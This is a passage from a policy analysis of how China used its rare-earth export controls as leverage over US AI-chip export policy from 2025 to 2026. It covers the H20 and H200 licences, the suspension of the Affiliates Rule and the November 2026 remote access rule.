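On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China in exchange for export licences. If Nvidia recovered all $15 billion it had expected to lose, Washington would collect $2.25 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025), Bessent said the revenue share was Trump's idea.

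Washington's share of the chip sales did nothing for Beijing, so it was not a concession to China. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, described it in *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) as an addition to a decision Washington had already made as part of the truce. Taking the payment suggests that the administration did not value the control highly, since a government that thinks a chip will strengthen a rival's military does not usually settle for a share of the sales.

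Bessent made the point more directly on 13 August, when he said the H20 raised no national security concerns and was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack", as Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export* (2025) reported. Two months earlier he had called it "a very upper-end chip". If the August description was sincere, C was close to zero and Beijing needed no leverage to get the H20. But the government had restricted the chip on security grounds in April and told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Bessent may have adopted his new view to justify a decision Trump had already made.

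Beijing's behaviour also leaves it unclear whether it traded magnets for the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security flaws, and officials warned companies against using it for government-related work. A government that had just traded scarce magnets for the chip would probably have welcomed it. But Chinese companies rushed to order it. Beijing may have wanted the computing power while pushing its companies towards Huawei, and it had little to lose by appearing unimpressed.

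### Did Commerce hold back new controls?

The *Financial Times* reported on 28 July, citing eight people including current and former officials, that the Bureau had for months been under instructions to avoid tough moves against China. OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China* summarises the account. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not reply to its questions, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025).

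Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and Rhodium Group's list of unfinished measures is consistent with the story. That month the Bureau had a draft rule covering subsidiaries of restricted companies and draft limits on foreign chipmakers' factories in China. But agencies often take a long time over such rules, so delay alone is weak evidence of a freeze. A strict freeze can't have begun before June, because the Bureau issued the Huawei guidance and the chip-software letters in May. It was over by September, when the Bureau issued the subsidiary rule, known as the Affiliates Rule.

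The sources gave two motives. Trump wanted a meeting with Xi that year, and some officials said they could not act because China might cut off magnets again. The first motive could have produced the same freeze without any rare-earth controls, since a president who wants a summit has reason to avoid new disputes. Fear of another cutoff would give Beijing especially useful leverage, because it would not have to make a request. The talks in Stockholm opened on the day of the report, and on 12 August the two governments extended their tariff truce by 90 days.

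### How well the evidence supports each concession

| Change in American policy | Evidence of a trade for rare earths | Main difficulty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff cut, May | factories were already short of magnets | both sides cut equally | contested |
| End of the AI Diffusion Rule, May | came within six weeks of China's controls | its own deadline was two days away | weak |
| Chip software, engines and ethane, July | both governments described an exchange | Washington had imposed the curbs only in May | well supported |
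| H20 licences, July | Lutnick said so, and Bessent and Sacks came close | June denials, MOFCOM's statement and Huang's lobbying | contested |
| Freeze on new controls, summer | eight sources, some of whom cited fear of retaliation | no official confirmation; Trump also wanted a summit | contested |
| 15% revenue share, August | none | the money went to Washington | weak |

The end of the Diffusion Rule looks even less like a concession because the Bureau issued its Huawei guidance the same day, warning the world against using China's best AI chip. An administration trying to please Beijing would have been unlikely to issue that warning then.

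Magnet shipments had reached a six-month high by July, and Washington did not restore the controls it had dropped that summer. These grades still stand, because American officials had good reason to expect another shortage if they broke the deal. MOFCOM still decided on each licence, and the truce ran for only 90 days at a time.

Washington refused to withdraw the Huawei guidance or to lift its ban on Nvidia's best chips and its controls on chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group calls the equipment controls "foundational", meaning that Washington intended them to hold back China's own chip production, whereas it had used the software curbs for bargaining. Beijing would have gained more from the removal of the equipment controls than from access to the H20, because better equipment would let Huawei make chips that no later American decision could take away.

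Washington may have refused simply because the equipment controls were too valuable to give up, though lobbying could also explain the pattern. Nvidia wanted to sell the H20, but as Rhodium Group points out, a company competing with Huawei would want the limits on Chinese chipmaking to stay.

Even a small concession could weaken those limits indirectly, because they depend on Japan and the Netherlands restricting their own equipment makers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allied governments to ask why they should turn down Chinese orders if Washington was willing to trade away its own restrictions.

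## What did the October 2025 escalation win?

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions from listed companies to the companies they owned. Ten days later Beijing announced its much wider rare-earth controls. By 10 November each government had suspended its new measures for a year. Both described the suspensions as part of a deal, so there is less doubt than with the H20 about whether there was an exchange. It is harder to judge how much Beijing gained.

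### Who the Affiliates Rule covered

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell them many American goods. Before September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless those were listed too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and buy through it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives this as the main reason for the change.

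The new rule covered any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50%. Listed parties were those on the Entity List or a list of military end users, and some targets of Treasury sanctions. In the Bureau's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C. C faces the stricter of A's and B's restrictions, even if those come from the smaller owner. The rule also covers company D if C owns half of it, even though A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 25%.

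The test depended on ownership, so a listed company could control another firm through board seats without bringing it under the rule, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The rule also left out companies in the United States. Exporters who knew that a customer had a listed owner, but not the size of its share, had to find out or apply for a licence. They were liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith.

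WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities under the rule, compared with about 1,300 already on the Entity List. This probably overstates the practical effect, because the count includes companies that had closed. WireScreen also had a commercial interest in a large number, since exporters would need such data to comply. Many other affected companies were Russian, and Kharon, another research firm, found hundreds in places such as the European Union, Singapore and Japan.

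The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expected a much smaller effect on its own workload, estimating in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* that a year without the rule would mean 245 fewer licence applications. But that number leaves out exporters who would have dropped a customer without applying because they expected a refusal.

WireScreen's count overstates the rule's effect on AI chip exports, because Washington already required licences to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. The rule mattered more for the parts, materials and software that unlisted subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers could still buy. It also widened the foreign direct product rules, so that a subsidiary of a company such as Huawei would need a licence for the same foreign-made goods as its parent.

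### From the new rule to the Busan meeting

MOFCOM called the Affiliates Rule "extremely egregious", according to The Sun. One of the notices MOFCOM announced on 9 October also included a 50% ownership test.

Both governments had prepared their measures in advance. The Bureau had a draft of its rule by July, and the docket number on the final text appears to begin with the date 9 May 2025. MOFCOM's notices were long and technical, so its officials had probably written much of them before 29 September. The Affiliates Rule may therefore explain the timing of Beijing's response better than its content.

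Trump then threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, which would have brought the total to 130%, including the 10% main tariff and the 20% fentanyl tariff. Washington had abandoned a total of 145% in May after about five weeks, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that he would keep the new tariff in place for long.

The trade fight had "shaken global markets" by the time the two presidents met, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi Meeting Ends After Around 90 Minutes of Trade Talks* (2025). That description doesn't separate alarm about rare earths from alarm about Trump's tariff. The escalation also did no lasting harm to Nvidia's shares. On the eve of the meeting, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, probably helped by Trump's hint that he might discuss its best chips with Xi.

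Officials negotiated the main terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October. The subjects included the threatened tariff, rare-earth supplies, port fees and farm purchases, according to Pillsbury. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the governments announced the agreement afterwards.

### What each side agreed

The table combines the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with MOFCOM's account of the talks and the notices that followed. The dates are the ones the governments set in 2025.

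| Government | Measure | Action | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | suspend | 9 November 2026 |
| United States | 20% fentanyl tariff | cut to 10% | none given |
| United States | 24 points of the main tariff | keep suspended, leaving 10% | 10 November 2026 |
| United States | measures against Chinese shipping | suspend | after one year |
| China | six notices of 9 October | suspend | 10 November 2026 |
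| China | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | suspend | 27 November 2026 |
| China | retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | suspend | none given |
| China | measures against American shipping | suspend | after one year |

Washington also did not impose the 100% tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). China promised to stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America and to end its investigations of American chip companies. It also promised to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

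MOFCOM listed the one-year suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the October notices in the same numbered item, while the White House listed them separately, under American and Chinese actions. Beijing suspended its notices on 7 November, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025), and Washington suspended its rule three days later, which suggests that neither government insisted on going last.

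The two governments disagreed more seriously about China's older controls. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it called the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. MOFCOM's statement mentioned neither general licences nor the April rules. The ministry promised only to suspend the 9 October measures and, in the meantime, to "study and refine specific plans".

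MOFCOM's version was closer to what happened. The April licensing system stayed in force, with general licences only for selected exporters, and American buyers still struggled to get yttrium in 2026. China also kept its ban on supplying the US military. According to the law firm GvW (2025), the ban also applies to re-exports, so a European company is not allowed to pass on Chinese magnets covered by the April rules to the American armed forces.

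The Affiliates Rule was the only US export control in the deal. The fact sheet listed no concessions on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment, and every company already on the Entity List stayed there.

### Why Beijing did not get Blackwell chips

On 29 October Trump called Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Xi. After the meeting he told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell." Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that the two discussed Nvidia's access to China only in general terms.

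The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Trump's advisers had talked him out of raising the subject. According to the journalist Keegan's summary of the report in *Trump's deal offering top Nvidia chips to China was nixed*, Trump was ready to offer Blackwell chips in return for relief on rare earths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Lutnick and Greer were among those who opposed the offer, warning him that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres.

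The *Journal*'s own text is less clear about Trump's motive. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China*, as reprinted by Magzter, says that Trump wanted to discuss Huang's request to allow the sales, and that Washington was preparing other concessions in return for Chinese exports. As with the H20, Nvidia's lobbying and the rare-earth threat were both reasons to allow a sale, and the *Journal*'s unnamed officials don't establish which moved Trump.

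Lutnick's position suggests that officials were willing to sell China an old chip but not a current one. In July he had defended selling the H20 as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and the same argument would have applied to Blackwell. But Blackwell would have added much more to China's computing power. In the earlier model, this was the concession for which C was too high for the same threat to succeed. Trump may have put C much lower than his advisers did, so the outcome depended on who could persuade him.

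There is little evidence that Beijing demanded Blackwell chips, so it would be wrong to say that Washington refused such a demand. According to *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, the Chinese government was still discouraging companies from buying even the H20. Huang said Beijing's attitude was the reason he had not applied for licences to sell Nvidia's newest chips in China. China's official account of the summit did not mention chips at all.

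That attitude may have been partly a bargaining position. Two people familiar with the Chinese market told Reuters that China did not want to settle for inferior chips, but one said buyers would still consider the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell. The White House then told other agencies that it would not permit sales of the B30A either, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia says no active talks on selling Blackwell chip to China* (de Sa-Mota, 2025). Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was less final about the full Blackwell. She said on 4 November that the administration was not interested in selling it to China "at this time", The Wire China reported.

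### A major control, or a return to September?

One reading of the deal is that Beijing forced Washington to withdraw an important security measure. The Bureau's statements support this reading. In September it wrote that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security, but six weeks later it went back to that standard. It said it would keep evaluating the matter during the suspension, but did not claim that the danger had passed.

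The suspension also went further than a deal with China required. As Baker McKenzie points out, it covered the affiliates of all listed companies, wherever they were. Subsidiaries of listed Russian companies were again free of automatic restrictions, although Moscow had no part in the deal. The Bureau had been working on the rule for months, which suggests that Washington valued it and makes giving it up stronger evidence of leverage. By contrast, the Bureau appears to have imposed the chip-software curbs of May in order to have something to trade.

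The rival explanations are weaker here than for the H20. Many exporters would have welcomed the suspension because checking ownership is expensive, but the Bureau said it had not considered the public comments on the rule when it suspended it. Trump's wish for a successful summit probably helped, but he could have met Xi without suspending the rule, and MOFCOM's statement pairs the suspension only with the October notices. Without those notices, Washington would probably have kept the rule.

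The other reading is that each side withdrew a measure only weeks old and returned to where it had stood in September. The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days, and a temporary licence exempted some transactions during that time, so companies never felt its full effect. China's notices lasted 29 days, and the part covering goods made in other countries was not due to start until December.

This second reading fits the Affiliates Rule and the October notices well, but not the whole deal. Washington halved a fentanyl tariff that it had imposed long before the autumn, and Beijing lifted an 11-month-old ban on gallium and germanium. The September starting point also already included China's April licensing system and three years of US chip controls, which both countries kept.

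Beijing therefore won a limited concession. It stopped Washington from adding a control that American officials wanted, which was easier than making them remove one that had already shaped China's chip industry. Beijing also gave up little if MOFCOM had prepared the October notices partly to trade them away, because it kept the licensing system that had caused the shortages in the spring.

### What became of the rule

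The Bureau wrote the 2025 suspension so that the rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless the Bureau acted again. Squire Patton Boggs thought this kept the rule available for use in negotiations. MOFCOM welcomed the pause and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

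The rule did not return. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months, and the Bureau extended the suspension to match. It published the extension on 9 November, a day before the rule would have taken effect again. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) confirms that the suspension runs through 10 January 2027 and that the Bureau has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule. China also extended the suspension of its October notices to 10 January on 9 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

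The matching dates are further evidence of an exchange. If the Bureau had decided the rule was too burdensome, it could have raised the ownership threshold or exempted more companies. Instead it left the text unchanged and, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), gave no substantive reason for the delay.

The rule will take effect in January 2027 unless the Bureau acts again. Until then, a listed Chinese company can still buy many American goods through a subsidiary that the Bureau has not listed.

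## Did the truce hold back US chip controls?

The truce probably delayed some US measures, but it did not prevent the one that mattered most for AI. For most of the year after the Busan meeting, Washington avoided new technology restrictions on China, and in December 2025 it loosened an existing one by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. In November 2026, with the truce still in force, it issued the broadest chip control of Trump's second term.

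### Did Beijing bargain for the H200?

Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December 2025. He wrote that he had informed Xi, that Nvidia could sell only to approved customers and that the US government would receive 25%. Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due to follow them stayed off limits. Allowing H200 sales was still a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 can do more than six times as many calculations per second.

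The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions in January 2026. For chips up to roughly the H200's level, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A seller had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, and could ship to China no more than half as much computing power as it sold in the United States. The seller also had to send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing. Chips made in Taiwan would therefore enter the United States on their way to China, which let Washington collect its 25% as an import tariff rather than an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

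There is little sign that Beijing bargained for the H200 decision. Trump's announcement named no Chinese promise in return, whereas Lutnick had tied the H20 to magnets within a day of Nvidia's news. China had also suspended its October notices a month earlier. Nvidia's lobbying fits the timing better, since Huang had met Trump on 3 December. The H200 was also an obvious compromise, because Trump's advisers had just talked him out of offering Blackwell. Trump may have wanted to please Xi before a planned visit to Beijing, but that would be a concession to a threat only if he feared what Beijing would do otherwise.

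Beijing itself then restricted the purchases. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit the H200 and had warned technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, according to Reuters, they approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips for a few large companies. But in late February Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing yet from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

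Officials probably wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told NDTV Profit in November 2026 that the priority was to "wean the country off the US within the next two to three years". The American terms also made the H200 more expensive and its supply less certain. Chinese companies could instead rent Nvidia chips in other countries without paying the 25% or clearing Chinese customs. Some probably valued access to those overseas data centres more than permission to buy an older chip.

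### The tacit bargain

NDTV Profit describes a "tacit understanding" in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Neither government has published such terms. This kind of understanding would be harder to document than a sale, because Washington would keep its side by doing nothing, so the evidence has to come from measures that it prepared and then shelved.

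Alper (2026), in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, cited unnamed sources who said that by early 2026 the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on the sale of Chinese equipment to US data centres. It had also paused proposed bans on TP-Link routers, on the American internet business of two other Chinese telecommunications companies, and on Chinese electric trucks and buses. After the October truce, managers told the Commerce Department staff who police foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

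Most of these measures would have kept Chinese products out of the United States, so they had little to do with China's access to AI chips. Only the limits on data-centre equipment came close to frontier AI policy. The truce can't explain the whole delay, because Alper's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, had been slow to advance the measures through much of 2025, before the truce. The Commerce Department said it was still using its powers against foreign technology risks.

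Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought the restraint would add to Beijing's leverage. He said that while Washington tried to escape Beijing's hold over rare earths, it was letting China gain new leverage through American telecommunications networks, data centres and electric vehicles.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China, which it denies. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed. He added that the Commerce Department "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*,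 2026).

The reason Commerce had not acted is disputed. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, cite unnamed sources who said Lutnick had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. Commerce denied that the confrontation took place, and a spokesperson called the account "false", according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

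Trump then publicly supported the sources' explanation. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing, and that without a delay "you could have a blow-up with China", as Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reported. This is stronger evidence than any available for the alleged freeze of summer 2025, because a president said on the record that fear of Beijing's reaction may have held up a security measure.

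But Trump was also defending Lutnick against the charge of protecting Nvidia, and some evidence supports that charge. According to Curi and Caputo, the *New York Times* reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The *Washington Post* reported a policy motive, which was to keep China reliant on American AI technology. Lutnick had given the same reason for selling the H20.

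The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement, which Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* summarises. They said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to in June 2025, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. By this account the government had not ignored Megaspeed, but the statement doesn't explain why Commerce left it off the Entity List.

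Fear of Beijing therefore probably contributed to the delay, but Trump did not say what a "blow-up" would involve. He may have meant another magnet shortage, new tariffs or a cancelled summit.

Bessent and Greer complained to Vice Premier He Lifeng in a video call in early November that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than promised, according to NDTV Profit. In the earlier model, each slow shipment raises q, the chance that Beijing cuts off supply even after a US concession, so Washington gains less by holding back on chip controls.

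### What the remote access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could often rent access to one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau's guidance had not treated providing computing capacity as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

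Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives restricted foreign companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

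TPP stands for total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP because it differs mainly in memory. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips that restricted customers can use. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758, close to the estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

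DeepSeek's training runs show how low the limit is. Its H800s had the same TPP as the H100. The table assumes that DeepSeek had rented the H800s abroad, and its third row is hypothetical.

| Chips available to Chinese customers | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 512 H800s (main training of R1) | 8.1 million | no |
| 757 H100s | 11.98 million | no |
| 500 H200s for one company and 300 for another at the same site | 12.7 million | yes |
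| 2,048 H800s (training of V3) | 32.4 million | yes |

An operator can't avoid the limit by moving the 300 chips in the third row to a second building if the two sites share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links are enough for the sites to count as connected. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit either, because the preamble extends the rule to data centres that serve a customer from an unrestricted country who is training models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

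Exporters have to find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the operator will not or cannot tell them, the Bureau presumes the exporter knows of a violation. The control also covers chips already abroad. The National Law Review (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation for the change of use if it starts renting installed chips to restricted customers above the limit.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant" or identify which prohibition the licence would exempt an operator from.

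A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

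Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, where the American government can more easily monitor how they use it. Overseas data centres can also serve them without a licence if the chips only run systems that recommend products or content, which helps Chinese shopping and video companies. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case, so officials could approve many of them.

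The same document formally cancelled Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the parameters of closed models. Washington had never enforced that control, and its removal gives Chinese companies little they did not already have. On chips, though, Washington has now restored a limit on Chinese use of third-country data centres, and the new limit is stricter in one respect. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice 12 million TPP without a licence as a low-volume order. China still had its April 2025 licensing system when Washington restored the limit, which makes it even less likely that Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 out of fear of Beijing.

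The rule could still fail in court. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud computing. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule could argue that the Bureau would not have supported the bill if it already had that power.

### How much Chinese computing is at stake?

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit. If China lost both sources entirely and replaced none of that computing power, it would have about 60% of the forecast total.

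The actual loss should be smaller. The forecast for rented computing covers some uses that the rule exempts, and other customers may get licences. Chinese companies can also rent smaller amounts from operators that stay under the limit and do not pool their chips. Renting this way would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for inference, where each site can serve its own users.

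Enforcement is the largest uncertainty. The Bureau must find out who uses chips located abroad, often through several layers of ownership, and it needs other governments' help. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let itself "be used to get around export controls", according to Global News. Singapore's police said the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does not condone businesses that deliberately use it to evade them, IBTimes UK reported. Commerce has threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations for countries that tolerate evasion.

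Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese laboratories and help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5% and those in Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) by 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. SMIC's gain fits Huang's earlier warning that chip controls would help Nvidia's Chinese rivals.

### Why Washington acted in November 2026

The rule's timing was awkward for the truce. The Bureau announced it just before Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

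The administration was already preparing the rule by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The events of November can therefore explain the rule's timing, but not why officials wanted it.

The Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections strengthened calls for tighter controls, and Democrats indicated that they would use the new Congress, which meets in January, to press the administration on AI chips. Acting in November was safer for the administration than having to explain to hostile committees why it had not acted.

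The Nvidia affair added to the pressure. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of spying for China, though the suspicion remains unproven. The affair mattered for policy because it made Nvidia's links with Megaspeed a national story and left the best-known opponent of chip controls on China briefly out of office. Also on 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

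Commerce also lost control of the rule's text. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce appears to be disclaiming responsibility in the announcement, whose wording shows how much American restraint had depended on which department was in charge.

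Bessent's role is the most telling because he led the trade talks and knew about the magnet shortages as well as anyone in the government. If he had expected Beijing to answer the rule with another cutoff, he would have had good reason to delay it at least until after Shenzhen. He may have concluded that Beijing was unlikely to retaliate, or that holding back was not securing enough magnets to justify it.

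In the model's terms, C had risen because going without the control now meant political damage as well as Chinese access to better chips. The political damage could ease again. Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and by 24 November it had. Trump also still distinguished between the best chips and older ones. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said the day after the announcement, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

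This makes American policy look inconsistent. A Chinese company may apply to import H200s under the January 2026 policy, but a Malaysian data centre needs a licence before it rents 800 of the same chip to that company. In both cases, though, Washington can now approve or refuse each application, much as MOFCOM does with magnets.

### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry condemned the rule on 17 November and promised "necessary measures". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule ran counter to the consensus between the two sides. MOFCOM said that week that the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Washington maintained that it had closed a loophole. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau claims that an existing control already covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre where a Chinese company uses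 more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

Beijing took no countermeasures in the next week. Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and their talks in Shenzhen were friendly. Then, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, three days before the suspension was due to end. Letting it expire would have been the easiest way to retaliate, because it required no action. The same day, or shortly after, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

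Bessent announced the main extension of the truce on 24 September, well before the rule came out, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Only the gallium decision came after the rule, so it is better evidence of how Beijing responded.

Reports differ on when that last extension ends. The Straits Times gives 10 January 2027, which matches the rest of the truce, while Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives 27 January and cites the *South China Morning Post*. Adding two months to the old date gives 27 January, so one of the two outlets may have assumed its date.

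| Date | What happens unless a government acts |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | the tariff truce ends; the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 notices return |
| 10 or 27 January 2027 | China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States returns |
| 19 January 2027 | public comment on the remote access rule closes |
| 17 February 2027 | data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit need a licence |

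Beijing may have held back because it was too weak to retaliate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. A new minerals ban would have strengthened the officials who wanted more controls, and Washington still had other controls it could use, including on chipmaking equipment. Trump also claimed that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. If Beijing believed him, it had reason to use its threat soon, so its restraint suggests that it either did not believe him or feared the American response more than losing its leverage.

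Another explanation is that Xi wanted calm for domestic reasons. He faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and is investigating senior officials, and a trade war would distract him from both. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, told The Straits Times that China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what to do. He expected China's response to depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies, which nobody could know before the Bureau decided on any licences.

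The third possibility is that Beijing was saving its threat for later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said it was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American control went further. The short extension is weak evidence of how Beijing saw the rule, because both governments had already chosen the 10 January date in September. It does fit Zhao's account, since it gives Beijing another decision to make in January.

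Patience and a threat held in reserve explain China's lack of formal countermeasures better than weakness does. China kept its April 2025 licensing system throughout, and it was delivering magnets slowly enough that American officials complained. It could slow deliveries further without announcing anything, so the lack of a formal response doesn't prove that Beijing did nothing. Weakness would be a more plausible explanation if the Bureau refused most of the data-centre licences and China still renewed the truce and delivered magnets on time.

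The threat still failed to stop the rule. Beijing had leverage over measures that Washington could postpone quietly, such as the Megaspeed listing, while few people outside the government were demanding them, but it had much less once inaction became a scandal. Its next chance to use that leverage is over enforcement, because the truce expires five weeks before existing data centres need their licences. Chinese negotiators could ask for lenient licensing decisions in return for another extension, which would be much harder to detect than a change to the rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December.

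## How long can the rare-earth threat last?

Beijing gains from holding a threat in reserve only if the threat will still work later. On 17 November 2026, two days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, which would leave Beijing little time to use its advantage. Japan's experience after 2010 suggests that the advantage lasts much longer, although buyers can reduce it.

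### Japan after 2010

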